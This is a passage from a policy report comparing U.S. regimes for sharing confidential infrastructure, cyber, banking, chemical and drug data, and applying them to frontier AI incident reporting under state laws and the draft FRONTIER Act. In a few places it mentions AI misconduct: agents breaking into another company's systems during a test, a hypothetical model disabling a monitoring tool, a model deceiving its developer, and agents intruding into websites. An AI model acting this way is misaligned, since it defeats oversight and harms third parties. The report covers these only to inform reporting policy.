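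A federal employee who knowingly discloses PCII without authority faces up to a year in prison and loses their job. That penalty doesn't cover state employees, so the arrangement requires states to apply their own law. CISA can also bar a state from receiving more PCII. The company that submitted the information can't sue under the statute, because Congress ruled out private lawsuits to enforce it.

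Strong protection did not bring in much information at first. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in April 2006 that the program had received about 290 submissions. GAO found that Homeland Security had not worked out what information it needed or how it would use the submissions. Companies had little reason to submit documents if nobody could tell them how the documents would be used.

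### What the 2015 law lets states do with threat data

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers a narrower kind of information than PCII does. Companies use it to share "cyber threat indicators", such as the address of a server that hackers are using, and "defensive measures", such as a filter that blocks it. A warning about an attack may be useless within a day, so the law has no validation process like the one for PCII.

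Any state, tribal or local government can receive a cyber threat indicator, and the sharing provisions in the U.S. Code exempt the indicator from every state records and open-meetings law. The state may use the indicator for the same purposes as a federal agency, including stopping or identifying cyber threats, preventing death or serious economic harm, and prosecuting certain crimes.

A company or federal agency can place lawful restrictions on an indicator it shares with a state, and the state must follow them if it passes the indicator on. This gives some legal force to handling labels, which would otherwise depend on custom.

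States may not use an indicator to regulate a company's lawful activities, and the ban expressly includes enforcement actions. They may still use indicators to inform new cybersecurity rules. For example, if indicators show that hackers are exploiting a flaw in hospital software, a state with the authority to do so can require hospitals to fix it.

The word "lawful" leaves some doubt about whether the ban protects a hospital that has already broken a security rule. A state could argue that it doesn't, but the state's enforcement action would still have to fit within the permitted uses, which concern threats and specific crimes and don't mention ordinary regulatory violations. A state that wants to impose a fine would be safer relying on evidence it collected itself.

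Besides confidentiality, companies keep their legal privilege when they share an indicator with the government. Under the liability section of the U.S. Code, a court must also promptly dismiss a lawsuit against a company for sharing an indicator in line with the law. Federal agencies must have sanctions for staff who knowingly misuse the system, but the sharing provisions set no penalty for state officials.

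### Two lapses and a December deadline

Congress passed the 2015 law for ten years, and it expired on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown. A stopgap law revived it later that autumn and extended it to 30 January 2026, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026). It then lapsed again for a few days.

On 3 February President Trump signed an extension to 30 September 2026. It applied retroactively from the original expiry date (Brown, 2026, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). Companies that had shared information during the gaps were therefore covered, though they could not have counted on this at the time.

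In September 2026 Congress extended the law once more, to 11 December. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reported on 23 November that the expiry date had not changed. Anyone sharing an indicator after 11 December should first check that Congress has acted. The law's expiry clause continues to protect information that companies shared while the law was in force.

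A longer renewal has broad support, but it is unclear how it would pass Congress. Section 1706 of the House's annual defense bill would extend the law through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks and utilities were among those asking Congress to keep that provision.

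But a Senate vote to begin debate on its own defense bill failed in July, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has also blocked a long-term renewal of the cyber information sharing law because he wants it to address free speech concerns, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

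The outcome matters for AI because GOLD EAGLE, the federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, relies on this law. In a July letter quoted by Federal News Network, industry associations told House leaders that the administration had made clear the program would be "fundamentally at risk" without the law's protections.

It is harder to tell how much sharing the law produces. Homeland Security shared 12 million indicators and defensive measures with private organizations in 2020, up from 300,000 in 2017, according to *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire* (Geltzer, 2025). Those totals don't show whether anyone found the information useful or how much of it reached states.

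The department's inspector general, however, found in August 2022 that most indicators lacked the context people needed to act on them. In September 2024 the office reported that the number of indicators shared through CISA's automated system had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022. Much of the drop occurred because one federal agency stopped contributing over security concerns.

That collapse happened while the legal protections were in force. The shutdown lapse seems to have had only a limited effect on sharing, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026). A few weeks without the law may not prove much, since companies could expect Congress to restore it. Still, the evidence suggests that legal protection alone won't sustain a sharing program that is poorly run or sends out information that isn't useful.

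GAO was more positive about privacy, finding in 2018 that federal agencies had met the law's requirements for protecting personal information in what they shared.

### Protecting reports that companies have to file

Congress took a different approach in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). It requires companies in critical sectors to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. Congress protected these mandatory reports almost as heavily as information that companies volunteer.

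The requirement isn't in force yet, because CISA has to finish a rule first. It published a proposal in April 2024 but missed Congress's deadline for the final version. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) attributes some of the delay to a Homeland Security shutdown.

CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and it was still there on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The final text and effective date are still unknown, but National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected date.

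Section 681e, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Information Shared with or Provided to the Federal Government*, exempts reports from federal, state and local records laws, and filing a report doesn't waive legal privilege. The same protections cover incident reports that companies submit to CISA voluntarily under the act.

CIRCIA addresses what states may do with the reports more fully than how they would get them. Its list of permitted disclosures and uses mentions only federal agencies and staff. Another provision directs CISA to give state and local governments anonymized reports on attack campaigns and trends. A state can therefore expect to learn, for example, that hackers are targeting water systems, but the act doesn't clearly entitle it to know which utility they hit.

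If a state learns about an incident only from a report to CISA, it can't use that information to regulate the company unless it expressly lets companies meet its own reporting requirement by filing with CISA. The exception is fair because a state that gave up its own separate report would otherwise be unable to act on what companies told it.

Section 681e separately limits this exception by keeping the report, and any document created solely to prepare it, out of evidence in every court and regulatory hearing, including state ones. A state regulator could use a report to decide what to investigate, but would have to prove its case with other records. It could still use the company's ordinary system logs, for example, because the company didn't create them solely for the report.

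Federal agencies have to share incident reports with each other under stricter terms. A company may not have to report to CISA if it has filed a similar report with another federal agency that has a sharing agreement with CISA. The statute excerpted by FindLaw requires these agreements to ensure that CISA receives the report by the company's original deadline. It also requires agencies to publish the agreements as far as practicable.

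CISA will need to protect a growing store of sensitive reports. In January 2024, intruders broke into the tool it had used to collect security information from high-risk chemical facilities. The agency found no evidence that they removed data, but warned companies that the intruders might have seen vulnerability assessments and site security plans. Section 681e requires CISA to protect reports to at least the federal standard for "moderate impact" systems, which won't always be enough for the most sensitive ones.

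### One attack, several records

Suppose hackers tamper with the pumps at a water utility in June 2027, after the CIRCIA rule has taken effect and Congress has renewed the 2015 law. The utility files an incident report with CISA and shares the hackers' server addresses as threat indicators. It also voluntarily submits a study of its weaknesses as PCII.

The state's drinking water regulator could receive the server addresses immediately and warn other utilities. If it has an arrangement with the PCII program manager, it could also get the study and use it to help secure the pumps. It would probably learn about the incident report only through an anonymized summary.

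If the regulator suspects that the utility ignored a state security rule, it can't reliably base a fine on any of these records. It should use its own powers to demand the utility's logs and maintenance records, and keep those documents separate from the federal ones so that it can prove where its evidence came from.

### How bank examiners share without waiving privilege

Bank regulators routinely share confidential information. A state-chartered bank has a state supervisor and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Federal law allows the two supervisors to take turns examining the bank, so each has to rely on the other's reports.

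Under 12 U.S.C. 1817(a)(2), state supervisors have access to federal examination reports on state-chartered banks. A federal banking agency may also give examination reports and other confidential supervisory information to any state agency that supervises or regulates the bank, without the bank's consent. The provision doesn't stop the state from using this information against the bank, and such a restriction would defeat the purpose of supervision.

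Examiners often see a bank's legal advice, such as a memo on whether certain loans broke the law. Sharing such advice usually risks waiving privilege. Under 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), however, a bank that gives privileged information to a federal banking agency or a state bank supervisor as part of a supervisory or regulatory process keeps its privilege against everyone else.

State attorneys general aren't on the list of protected recipients, so a bank takes a greater risk in giving them the same memo. New York's Department of Financial Services is a bank supervisor and will also contain the new frontier AI office. Because the section covers information from "any person", an AI developer could argue that it covers legal advice given to that office. But Congress was plainly thinking about bank supervision, so a developer would be unwise to rely on the argument.

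Section 1828(x) protects privilege but doesn't exempt information from state records laws. Federal regulators instead claim ownership of the information. Under the Federal Reserve's rules, its confidential supervisory information remains the Board's property even after someone else receives it. A state agency's own exemption for bank examinations may also apply. These protections are less certain than a federal statute that overrides state records laws, but bank regulators have long experience making them work.

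Confidential supervisory documents count as government property, so taking them can be theft. In 2014 a Goldman Sachs banker who had worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York got such documents from a former colleague there. Both men pleaded guilty to theft of government property. Goldman paid New York's Department of Financial Services $50 million in 2015 and the Federal Reserve $36.3 million in 2016.

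A larger breach quickly reduced banks' confidence in their regulator. In April 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told Congress that hackers had read staff emails containing highly sensitive information about banks' finances. Bloomberg reported that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon then cut back on sending the agency information electronically. Banks have little choice about cooperating with their supervisor, so companies in a voluntary program would probably cut back more after a similar breach.

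### Chemical data on written request

The Toxic Substances Control Act requires EPA to give a state confidential information about chemicals if the state asks in writing and needs the information to administer or enforce a law (15 U.S.C. 2613(d)(4)). The state must also have an agreement with EPA showing that it has the authority to keep the information confidential and will protect it about as carefully as EPA does.

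For instance, a state might find an unfamiliar chemical in a river and suspect a nearby plant. The plant's owner may have reported the chemical to EPA and claimed its identity as a trade secret. Once the state has an agreement with EPA, it can request the identity and use it in a case against the company.

Unlike PCII protection, the act does not override state records laws. EPA must be satisfied that the state already has legal authority to withhold the information. A state whose records law lacks a suitable exemption may therefore need to amend it before qualifying, which could take a legislative session.

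Anyone who gets access under this section, including a state employee, can face a fine and up to a year in prison for willfully disclosing the information to a person they know isn't entitled to it. The PCII statute, by contrast, leaves penalties for state employees to state law.

Congress also limited what companies can keep secret. Health and safety studies generally can't be kept confidential, although details of manufacturing processes in them can. Most confidentiality claims expire after ten years unless the company justifies an extension. EPA must review most claims to hide a chemical's identity and at least a quarter of the other claims that need justification.

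GAO reported in 2005 that about 95% of companies' notices for new chemicals contained some information claimed as confidential. State officials wanted this information for work such as emergency planning, but the act then gave EPA no general way to share it with them. Congress added the current process for sharing it in 2016.

An official dealing with a chemical spill may also not have time to arrange a written agreement. In an emergency, the act therefore lets state health and environmental officials, doctors and first responders get the information first and sign a confidentiality agreement afterwards if EPA or the company asks for one.

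### Drug data and the state's written assurances

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may share confidential commercial information with state officials under 21 CFR 20.88, but it doesn't have to. The state agency must first explain in writing its legal authority to protect the information. It must also promise not to release the information unless the company gives written permission or FDA confirms that it is no longer confidential.

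FDA can then share the information if the company authorizes it in writing. Without that authorization, FDA can still share if disclosure would benefit public health because the state has relevant information of its own or can act faster. For example, a state pharmacy regulator might be able to close an unsafe compounding business within days, while FDA was still preparing a case.

The regulation treats trade secrets, such as the method for making a drug, more strictly than other commercial information. A visiting state scientist may see trade secrets when necessary for a joint review or training program on FDA's premises, but a state inspector can't get them simply by asking. The scientist must promise confidentiality and have no disqualifying financial interest in the industry, and FDA keeps physical control of the documents.

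FDA can also commission a state official to carry out work under federal law. A commissioned official has the same status as a special federal employee for access to FDA records, so FDA can work closely with one trusted inspector without opening its files to the whole state agency.

Like the chemical law, the regulation relies on the state's own authority to refuse records requests. It sets no penalty for a state that breaks its promise, although FDA could stop sharing. Federal law separately makes it a crime to reveal trade secrets about manufacturing methods if they were obtained under certain FDA powers.

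Under this arrangement, officials may discover during an emergency that a state has not given the required assurances. The list of clinics that bought a contaminated drug can be confidential commercial information, so a state that has already given its assurances can start calling those clinics sooner than one whose lawyers are still writing them.

### The six regimes compared

| | Who may receive it | Condition | Permitted use | State records laws | Penalty for misuse |
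|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCII | State and local governments | Normally an arrangement with CISA; the company's consent for onward sharing | Protecting infrastructure or pursuing crimes | Federal law overrides them | State law for state employees; loss of access; prison for federal employees |
| 2015 sharing law (expires 11 December 2026 unless extended) | State and local governments | Any lawful limit the sender sets | Cyber defense, serious threats and certain crimes; no regulation of lawful activity | Federal law overrides them | Sanctions for federal staff; none specified for state officials |
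| CIRCIA (final rule pending) | States get anonymized reports on trends | No clear route to an identified report | No regulation based solely on a report to CISA, unless the state accepts that report in place of its own | Federal law overrides them | None specified in section 681e |
| Banking | State agencies that supervise or regulate the bank | Federal agency's decision, except for reports a state supervisor is entitled to see | Supervision, including enforcement | Federal ownership claim and state exemptions | Possible prosecution for theft of government property |
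| Chemicals | State, local and tribal governments | Written request and an agreement with EPA | Administering or enforcing a law | State must have its own authority to withhold | Up to a year in prison, including for state employees |
| Drugs | State officials | Written assurances and an FDA finding; stricter limits for trade secrets | Cooperative regulation and law enforcement | State must have its own authority to withhold | None in the regulation; a separate crime covers some trade secrets |

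## How frontier AI reporting differs from energy and the other sectors

A sharing rule for frontier AI can borrow much from energy, banking and the other regulated sectors. But some of their rules work only because federal and state governments agree on their respective roles, or because so many companies report that no individual company can be identified.

### What the sectors have in common

A few large companies hold most of the information about frontier AI, as in much of the electricity industry. According to CSIS, only a handful of firms have the computing resources, expertise and money to keep building larger models. A developer would profit from reading a rival's filing, just as a power company would from reading a competitor's bids. Incidents also cross borders in both industries. A failure on one part of the grid can cut power in several states, and OpenAI's agents broke into another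 company's systems while running in a test.

Federal law bars states from releasing CEII and PCII under their records laws, and the same ban would work for frontier AI without changes. A report on how a model breaks into networks is dangerous in the same way as a study of which substations to destroy, so it needs the same protection in every state that receives it, which only Congress can provide.

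The chemical law's general ban on keeping health and safety studies confidential would work for frontier AI with some changes. An AI rule could give less protection to the conclusion that a model is dangerous than to the method for making it misbehave. The line is harder to draw for AI, because an attacker may learn what to try from a precise description of what a model can do.

### A disputed division of work

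FERC and the state commissions argue about the limits of their powers, but neither disputes that the other should regulate electricity companies. In frontier AI, by contrast, state laws require reporting, companies volunteer for federal testing, and the federal administration opposes many state AI laws.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress has usually preempted state laws on new technologies for one of three reasons: to stop conflicting rules from fragmenting an industry, to restrain states that would in effect regulate everyone else, or to draw on federal expertise, especially in national security. Supporters of AI preemption use all three. But Congress does not typically remove state laws without replacing them with a federal rule, so reporting will probably continue at one level or the other, and a sharing rule should work in either case.

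The National Governors Association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026) announced principles on 22 November that a bipartisan group of governors had developed, partly to inform the incoming Congress. Under these principles, the federal government would oversee risks of national and international scope, while states would govern how people use AI in areas the states already oversee, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Catastrophic risk from frontier models seems to fall to the federal government under this division. But if a model helped someone attack a state's hospitals, the governor would still have to manage the emergency, so a state that gave up regulating developers could still need their incident reports.

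The July version of the FRONTIER Act gave states a role of this kind. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, state attorneys general who opted in would have received incident reports and redacted audit reports, and could have enforced penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The summary does not mention state emergency agencies, which would need the reports sooner.

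FERC's duty to give states useful reports would not yet work for frontier AI, because it depends on Congress recognizing that states have a regulatory role, and a similar duty on CAISI could discourage developers from submitting models. PJM's certification process would work with changes. A state AI agency could show that it can keep information confidential without anyone deciding whether the state should regulate AI. However, the federal agency reviewing the certification might belong to an administration that wants to eliminate the state's law, so fixed criteria would matter more than they do in energy, as would PJM's rule that a certification counts as approved if nobody acts within 90 days.

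### OpenAI's argument about what states can do

OpenAI supports state frontier AI laws, but with limits. Its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, warned policymakers against "mission creep." He argued that states should not manage significant national security risks, because they would in effect be deciding for the whole country. He also argued for leaving highly technical reviews to federal experts, because they have more resources, access to classified systems and the capacity to work closely with OpenAI's staff.

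Six weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) had asked Congress to go further and preempt state laws on the same risks once a comprehensive federal framework existed.

The evidence supports OpenAI's position on technical reviews. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version of SB 53 reported that the state's Justice Department expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year. The staff would have been attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, supported by outside consultants. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), the Great American AI Act would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI.

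Bullock, who writes for the Institute for Law & AI, agrees with OpenAI about capacity. He argues that Illinois cannot competently run a complex auditing program for out-of-state technology companies, and that the state government "on its best day" has a small fraction of the capacity the federal government has on its worst. Yet he opposed the House draft as written because it would have preempted far more than the three frontier AI laws. He would accept losing those laws in exchange for strong federal equivalents.

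State officials have mostly replied that someone has to act while Congress doesn't. Scott Wiener, the California senator who wrote SB 53, made that case in a Washington speech in February, according to Route Fifty's *California senator dings ‘ham handed’ approach to AI preemption* (2026). The California Attorney General, opposing an attempt to put preemption in the annual defense bill, wrote that federalism had let states "respond swiftly and effectively to emerging technologies." According to Keith, Doug Fiefia, the Republican behind Utah's frontier AI bill, said of a proposed three-year preemption that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

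Frazier, a legal scholar, rejected this reasoning in testimony to the House Judiciary Committee. In his view, the federal government alone is responsible for matters that affect the country's economic and political stability, and its failure to act doesn't give states that responsibility. But states already supervise banks and electricity companies, whose failures can hurt the whole country, so national importance alone can't be enough to exclude the states.

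*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, takes a position between the two. It would let a strong federal law displace state rules on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but proposes that states keep full authority until Congress enacts and implements one.

The state officials discussed preemption in general and mostly didn't answer OpenAI's point about technical skill. The legislators behind the three state laws don't seem to expect state agencies to check models themselves. In September they called on developers to agree to pace their work, with third parties verifying compliance (Office of Sen. Scott Wiener, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, 2026).

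A stronger reply is that a state can use a report without conducting a technical review. It doesn't need a testing laboratory to warn its hospitals or ask a company what went wrong. Lehane himself includes reporting of serious incidents among the elements that state laws should have in common. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, yet his bill would have sent incident reports to a Utah office within 15 days, as Broadband Breakfast reports.

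If states lack experts, they have more reason to send technical questions to CAISI and get its conclusions back. OpenAI's blueprint proposes mandatory CAISI evaluations of the most capable models, and would have developers publish the findings and explain how they responded. State officials could then read those findings without having to request them. OpenAI has an interest in this plan, since CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not block a release.

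FERC can lend its experts to a state at the state's expense, and this power could be adapted for frontier AI. An expert lent by CAISI could explain a test result to a state without the state having to repeat the test. CAISI would need legal authority to lend its experts and enough staff to spare.

### A weakness with no location

When FERC holds a study of a vulnerable substation, it can fairly easily tell which state commission needs the study. A flaw in a widely used model matters in all 50 states, so location can't narrow the list of recipients. Most states have no law that specifically protects such filings, so they shouldn't all receive the full report.

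The 2015 cybersecurity law is a better model than CEII because it lets governments quickly share a server address without details of the incident behind it. An AI warning could similarly tell every state which product to stop using or which setting to change, while only a few agencies received the technical details. The approach would need changes, because many AI weaknesses can't be reduced to something as simple as a server address, and a warning that describes a weakness in too much detail gives readers instructions for exploiting it.

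Information about frontier AI also goes out of date quickly. An assessment of the most capable model in April 2026 was a poor guide to the most capable one five months later. Anthropic announced Mythos that April, and the model's ability to find software vulnerabilities alarmed the White House. By early September OpenAI had unveiled GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, as the Office of Sen. Scott Wiener noted.

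When a company objects to a state employee's request for CEII, FERC's notice periods add up to at least ten business days. A state could tolerate that delay for a quarterly internal-use summary, but it would be too long during an incident. FERC's exception for urgent sharing, with notice to the company afterwards, fits incidents better than its ordinary process.

CEII's five-year protection period is much too long for some AI reports, because the developer may fix the flaw within weeks. It could be too short for others, because a technique that defeats one model's safeguards may work on its successors, and a developer can't repair a stolen copy of a model. The rule for nuclear shipments, which keeps information secret until the danger ends, would fit AI reports if someone also checked that the fix worked and that other companies' models do not share the flaw.

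### Five companies and one anonymous report

Suppose five companies (the number that have testing agreements with CAISI) file reports with California, and the state publishes this sentence in a yearly summary: "A developer reported that a model in internal use disabled a monitoring tool, and the developer withdrew the model for nine days."

A reader with no other information has a one in five chance of guessing the source. But suppose it is public knowledge that company A had no unreleased model that year, that companies B and C used theirs without interruption, and that company D postponed a launch by nine days in May. Anyone who follows the industry would suspect D, even though the state removed its name.

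The companies themselves can work out more, because each knows what it filed. If the summary counts six incidents and company E reported five of them, E knows that one of its four rivals reported the sixth. If only two companies file, each can calculate the other's total.

Frontier AI reports could come from as few as two companies. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted only three models above the computing threshold as of May 2026, all from OpenAI and xAI. Because the count relies on outside estimates, the real number may well be higher. Some federal information could come from an even smaller group, because the FRONTIER Act would require continuing independent assessment only of developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

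According to CalMatters, California's summary will cover reports from both developers and the public. If the state doesn't separate the two, it will be harder to work out what developers reported, but readers won't be able to tell whether an increase comes from developers or the public.

The anonymized trend reports that CISA must produce under CIRCIA are unsuitable as the main way for governments to share information about AI incidents. Anonymity can protect a water utility because there are so many of them. An AI incident report detailed enough to be useful will often identify its source, so officials should handle it as though the company's name were still on it. FERC's approach of sending the document with the company's name on it and controlling who reads it fits better. In public reports, a state could combine several years of incidents and leave out dates, though readers would learn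 less.

### Forms, severity scales and cleared staff

Federal and state bank examiners have long used a common rating system, CAMELS, which runs from 1 for a sound bank to 5 for one close to failure. A state supervisor who sees a federal rating of 4 knows the bank is in trouble without interpreting the examiner's prose.

The state AI laws require nearly the same facts, which helps, but most of the substance goes into a short free-text statement. Apart from the 24-hour rule, the laws don't grade incidents by severity, so two officials could read the same report and disagree about whether to alert the governor immediately.

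The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models has a more detailed scale. According to CSIS, it gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for harm to health, rights, property or the environment. OpenAI says American companies have signed the code, so some developers may already sort incidents this way. The categories leave out a model that deceives its developer before anyone is hurt, the only near miss the state laws cover.

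A single score like the banks' does not fit yet, because governments have seen too few AI incidents to agree on what each score means. The European categories would fit with an added level for deception and other near misses. Officials should use them to decide how fast to share a report, but should not turn them into a second set of legal deadlines.

Federal legislation may not produce a common form for incident reports soon. The FRONTIER Act would set 180-day deadlines for three sets of rules, none of which covers the format of these reports. Without minimum standards, incident reports could contain little detail. Bullock describes this problem in the safety framework that SB 53 requires xAI to publish, which complies with the law but covers the company's practices only in cursory and general terms.

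Even a good reporting form is useful only if the people who receive it are qualified to read it. On 17 November New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the state's AI laws, including the RAISE Act, and was still hiring lawyers for it later that month, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). The unit appears to be the first state enforcement team in the country devoted solely to AI. Lawyers can bring a case, but staff need a security clearance and technical training to read a classified evaluation.

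The FDA's practice of commissioning individual state officials would suit frontier AI reporting with some changes. A state might need only one or two technical people with clearances to work alongside CAISI and advise the governor. Congress would have to give CAISI a similar commissioning power, and the state would have to keep those people out of penalty cases for developers to trust the arrangement.

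### One record with several uses

In the energy and cybersecurity regimes, different documents usually serve different purposes, as the water utility's threat indicators, security study and logs did. But an emergency agency could use a single AI incident report to help contain the harm, a prosecutor could use it to seek a penalty, and national security officials could use it to learn what a model can do.

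States may also take enforcement action under laws other than their AI laws. Legal 500 reports that a few states have sued, or are considering suing, over AI agents that intruded into other organizations' websites, and that attorneys general have generally relied on consumer protection laws in these cases. Thirteen new attorneys general, some of whom campaigned on AI safety, take office in January 2027. A promise not to use a shared report for penalties under SB 53 would not protect a developer from a consumer protection suit based on the same report.

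The federal government could also use a report in ways the state that sent it did not expect. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The official who received incident reports would work in the same department, so a state that sent Commerce a report for technical advice might trigger a suspension. A rule that limited the department to giving advice would be a mistake, because if the danger were real, a suspension would be a good reason to have sent the report.

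The 2015 cybersecurity law bans using shared information to regulate a company. That ban does not suit incident reports that developers must file, because states collect them partly for enforcement. It would suit CAISI's test results, which depend on the developer's cooperation, if it were changed, mainly by adding an exception for stopping imminent harm.

CIRCIA's ban on using reports as evidence also suits frontier AI reporting, with some changes. If the ban applied to copies shared between governments, a state could use another government's report to decide what to investigate, but would have to gather its own evidence to impose a penalty. The ban would need an exception for cases about false statements in a report, because the report itself is the evidence in those cases.

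## Writing a federal-state sharing rule for frontier AI

A sharing rule for frontier AI has to specify whether agencies must share or may choose to, which records and recipients the rule covers, what recipients may do with the information, and when the information stops being protected. The June discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) addresses several of these questions. It would let state attorneys general receive federal AI safety reports and sue developers that break the federal law.

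As a single bill, the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026), so its sponsors divided most of it into 11 bills instead. None had reached the House floor by mid-September. The frontier safety provisions became a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which went to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Representative Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

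The FRONTIER Act kept most of the June draft's sharing clauses, including some of their mistakes. Trahan's revised version may correct them, but a drafter should check.

### Which records the June draft covers

The draft's sharing clauses are in sections 111 and 112. Its ban on regulatory use is in section 102, which would add section 5304 to an existing AI law. The three sections don't fit together well.

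| Record | Can a state attorney general opt in to receive it? | Does the draft exempt it from FOIA? | Does the ban on regulatory use cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report to CAISI | Yes, under 111(h) | No | Probably not |
| Report on catastrophic risk, including from internal use | Yes, under 111(h) | Only if it counts as volunteered | Possibly |
| 24-hour emergency report | No | No | No |
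| Audit report and later updates | Yes, under 112(i) | Yes, under 112(o) | Unclear |
| Developer's own report after an audit | No | Yes, under 112(o) | Arguably |
| Information volunteered for testing | No | Yes, under 5304(d) | Yes |
| CAISI's own test findings | No | Not clearly | Not clearly |

Section 5304(d) protects information that a company or evaluator gives CAISI "pursuant to subsection (c)", which lists CAISI's duties. No federal, state, local or tribal government could use that information "to regulate an activity of such entity". Incident reports arrive under section 111 instead, so the ban probably doesn't cover them.

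Reports on catastrophic risk are harder to classify. The draft directs CAISI to set up a channel for them but doesn't require anyone to file one. A developer could therefore argue that its report is "voluntarily provided information" under subsection (c). A state attorney general might then receive the report but be unable to act on it. The FRONTIER Act largely removes this argument by requiring large developers to file a summary of internal-use risk every three months, or on another agreed schedule.

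The worst conflict concerns audit reports. CAISI would license private auditors to examine large developers, and subsection (c) lists reviewing their reports among CAISI's duties, so the ban seems to cover those reports. But the same subsection directs CAISI to refer problems it finds in them for enforcement.

A court could reconcile the two by holding that the ban protects only the entity that supplied the information. The auditor submits the audit report, so the ban would protect the auditor but not the developer. That would be odd, since CAISI must be able to revoke a bad auditor's license. A court could also decide that "regulate" doesn't include enforcing the act itself. The drafters could avoid the question by adding one sentence that exempts everything filed under sections 111 and 112 from the ban.

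State attorneys general could also sue a developer for a material misrepresentation in the report it files after an audit, but section 112(i) gives them no right to receive that report. The FRONTIER Act has the same gap.

The July bill adds a conflict over whether states receive redacted or full assessments. Section 5(j) sends state attorneys general a redacted copy of each independent assessment, while section 5(k) lets them opt in to receive the assessment reports, without mentioning redaction. A state would argue that 5(k) must entitle it to the full text, because otherwise 5(k) would add nothing to 5(j). The developer could answer that section 5(n) gives only federal officials access to unredacted reports. The developer has the slightly better argument, because 5(k) also covers supplemental reports and so would add something even if the copies were redacted.

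### Duty or discretion

If sharing is discretionary, an agency can refuse for a good reason, such as a recent cyberattack on the recipient or a report that concerns an open criminal investigation. But an official who dislikes the other government's AI policy can also refuse every request. A duty to share prevents that and saves time during an incident, because nobody has to argue for each report.

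The June draft lets the state choose whether to receive reports, which is closer to a duty to share them. However, a state attorney general can opt in only under regulations that the Commerce Department has no deadline to write. The FRONTIER Act sets no deadline either, and provides only that the new Under Secretary "may" write the regulations. A department opposed to state enforcement could keep states waiting indefinitely. The right to receive reports should begin on a fixed date, whether or not the regulations exist.

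A duty suits the reports that developers have to file better than the information they volunteer.

Neither text requires states to send anything to the federal government. If federal law sets only a minimum standard, states will continue to collect their own reports, which CAISI may need. Congress may not be able to order state officials to hand them over. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that the federal government can't conscript state officers to run a federal program, though the Court left open whether Congress can require them to supply information. Congress could avoid the problem by making two-way sharing a condition of opting in.

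### Which records to share

Thurnherr's 2025 scheme for AI safety institutes sorts information into what they should share, what they should withhold and what they should decide case by case. American records could be sorted the same way:

- **Share:** the date and nature of an incident, the model involved, whether the danger continues, and what people can do to protect themselves.
- **Withhold:** model weights, working instructions for defeating safeguards, legal advice, and the names of employees who report concerns.
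- **Decide case by case:** test findings on unreleased models, internal-use summaries, and details of how a developer guards its weights.

A fixed list of shareable records is quicker to apply and harder to manipulate, but case-by-case decisions work better for records the drafters didn't foresee. If the rule allows case-by-case decisions, it should name the official who makes them and set a deadline. Otherwise, a difficult request can go unanswered until the information is useless.

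A single incident report can contain information from all three groups. Developers should therefore put the technical details in a separate annex, so an agency can send the main report immediately without redacting it.

The June draft leaves the most urgent reports, those due within 24 hours, out of its rule for sharing with states. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says in its summary that these reports go to CAISI and that state attorneys general can receive them too. But under the draft's text, developers must send them to a law enforcement agency, and the sharing rule in section 111(h) covers only reports submitted to CAISI's director. A state that opts in could therefore receive every routine report but not the 24-hour ones. The FRONTIER Act repeats this wording.

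Rival bills in Congress would give authorities different information to share. A June text of the AI Incident Reporting Act (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require developers to report some near misses, where luck rather than the developer's safeguards prevented harm. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would instead create a voluntary reporting system. If Congress chose Warner's approach, a duty to share mandatory reports would cover very little.

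### Which state office

Choosing attorneys general is practical because every state has one and their offices are used to handling confidential evidence. They can also use the reports to enforce the federal law, as both texts allow.

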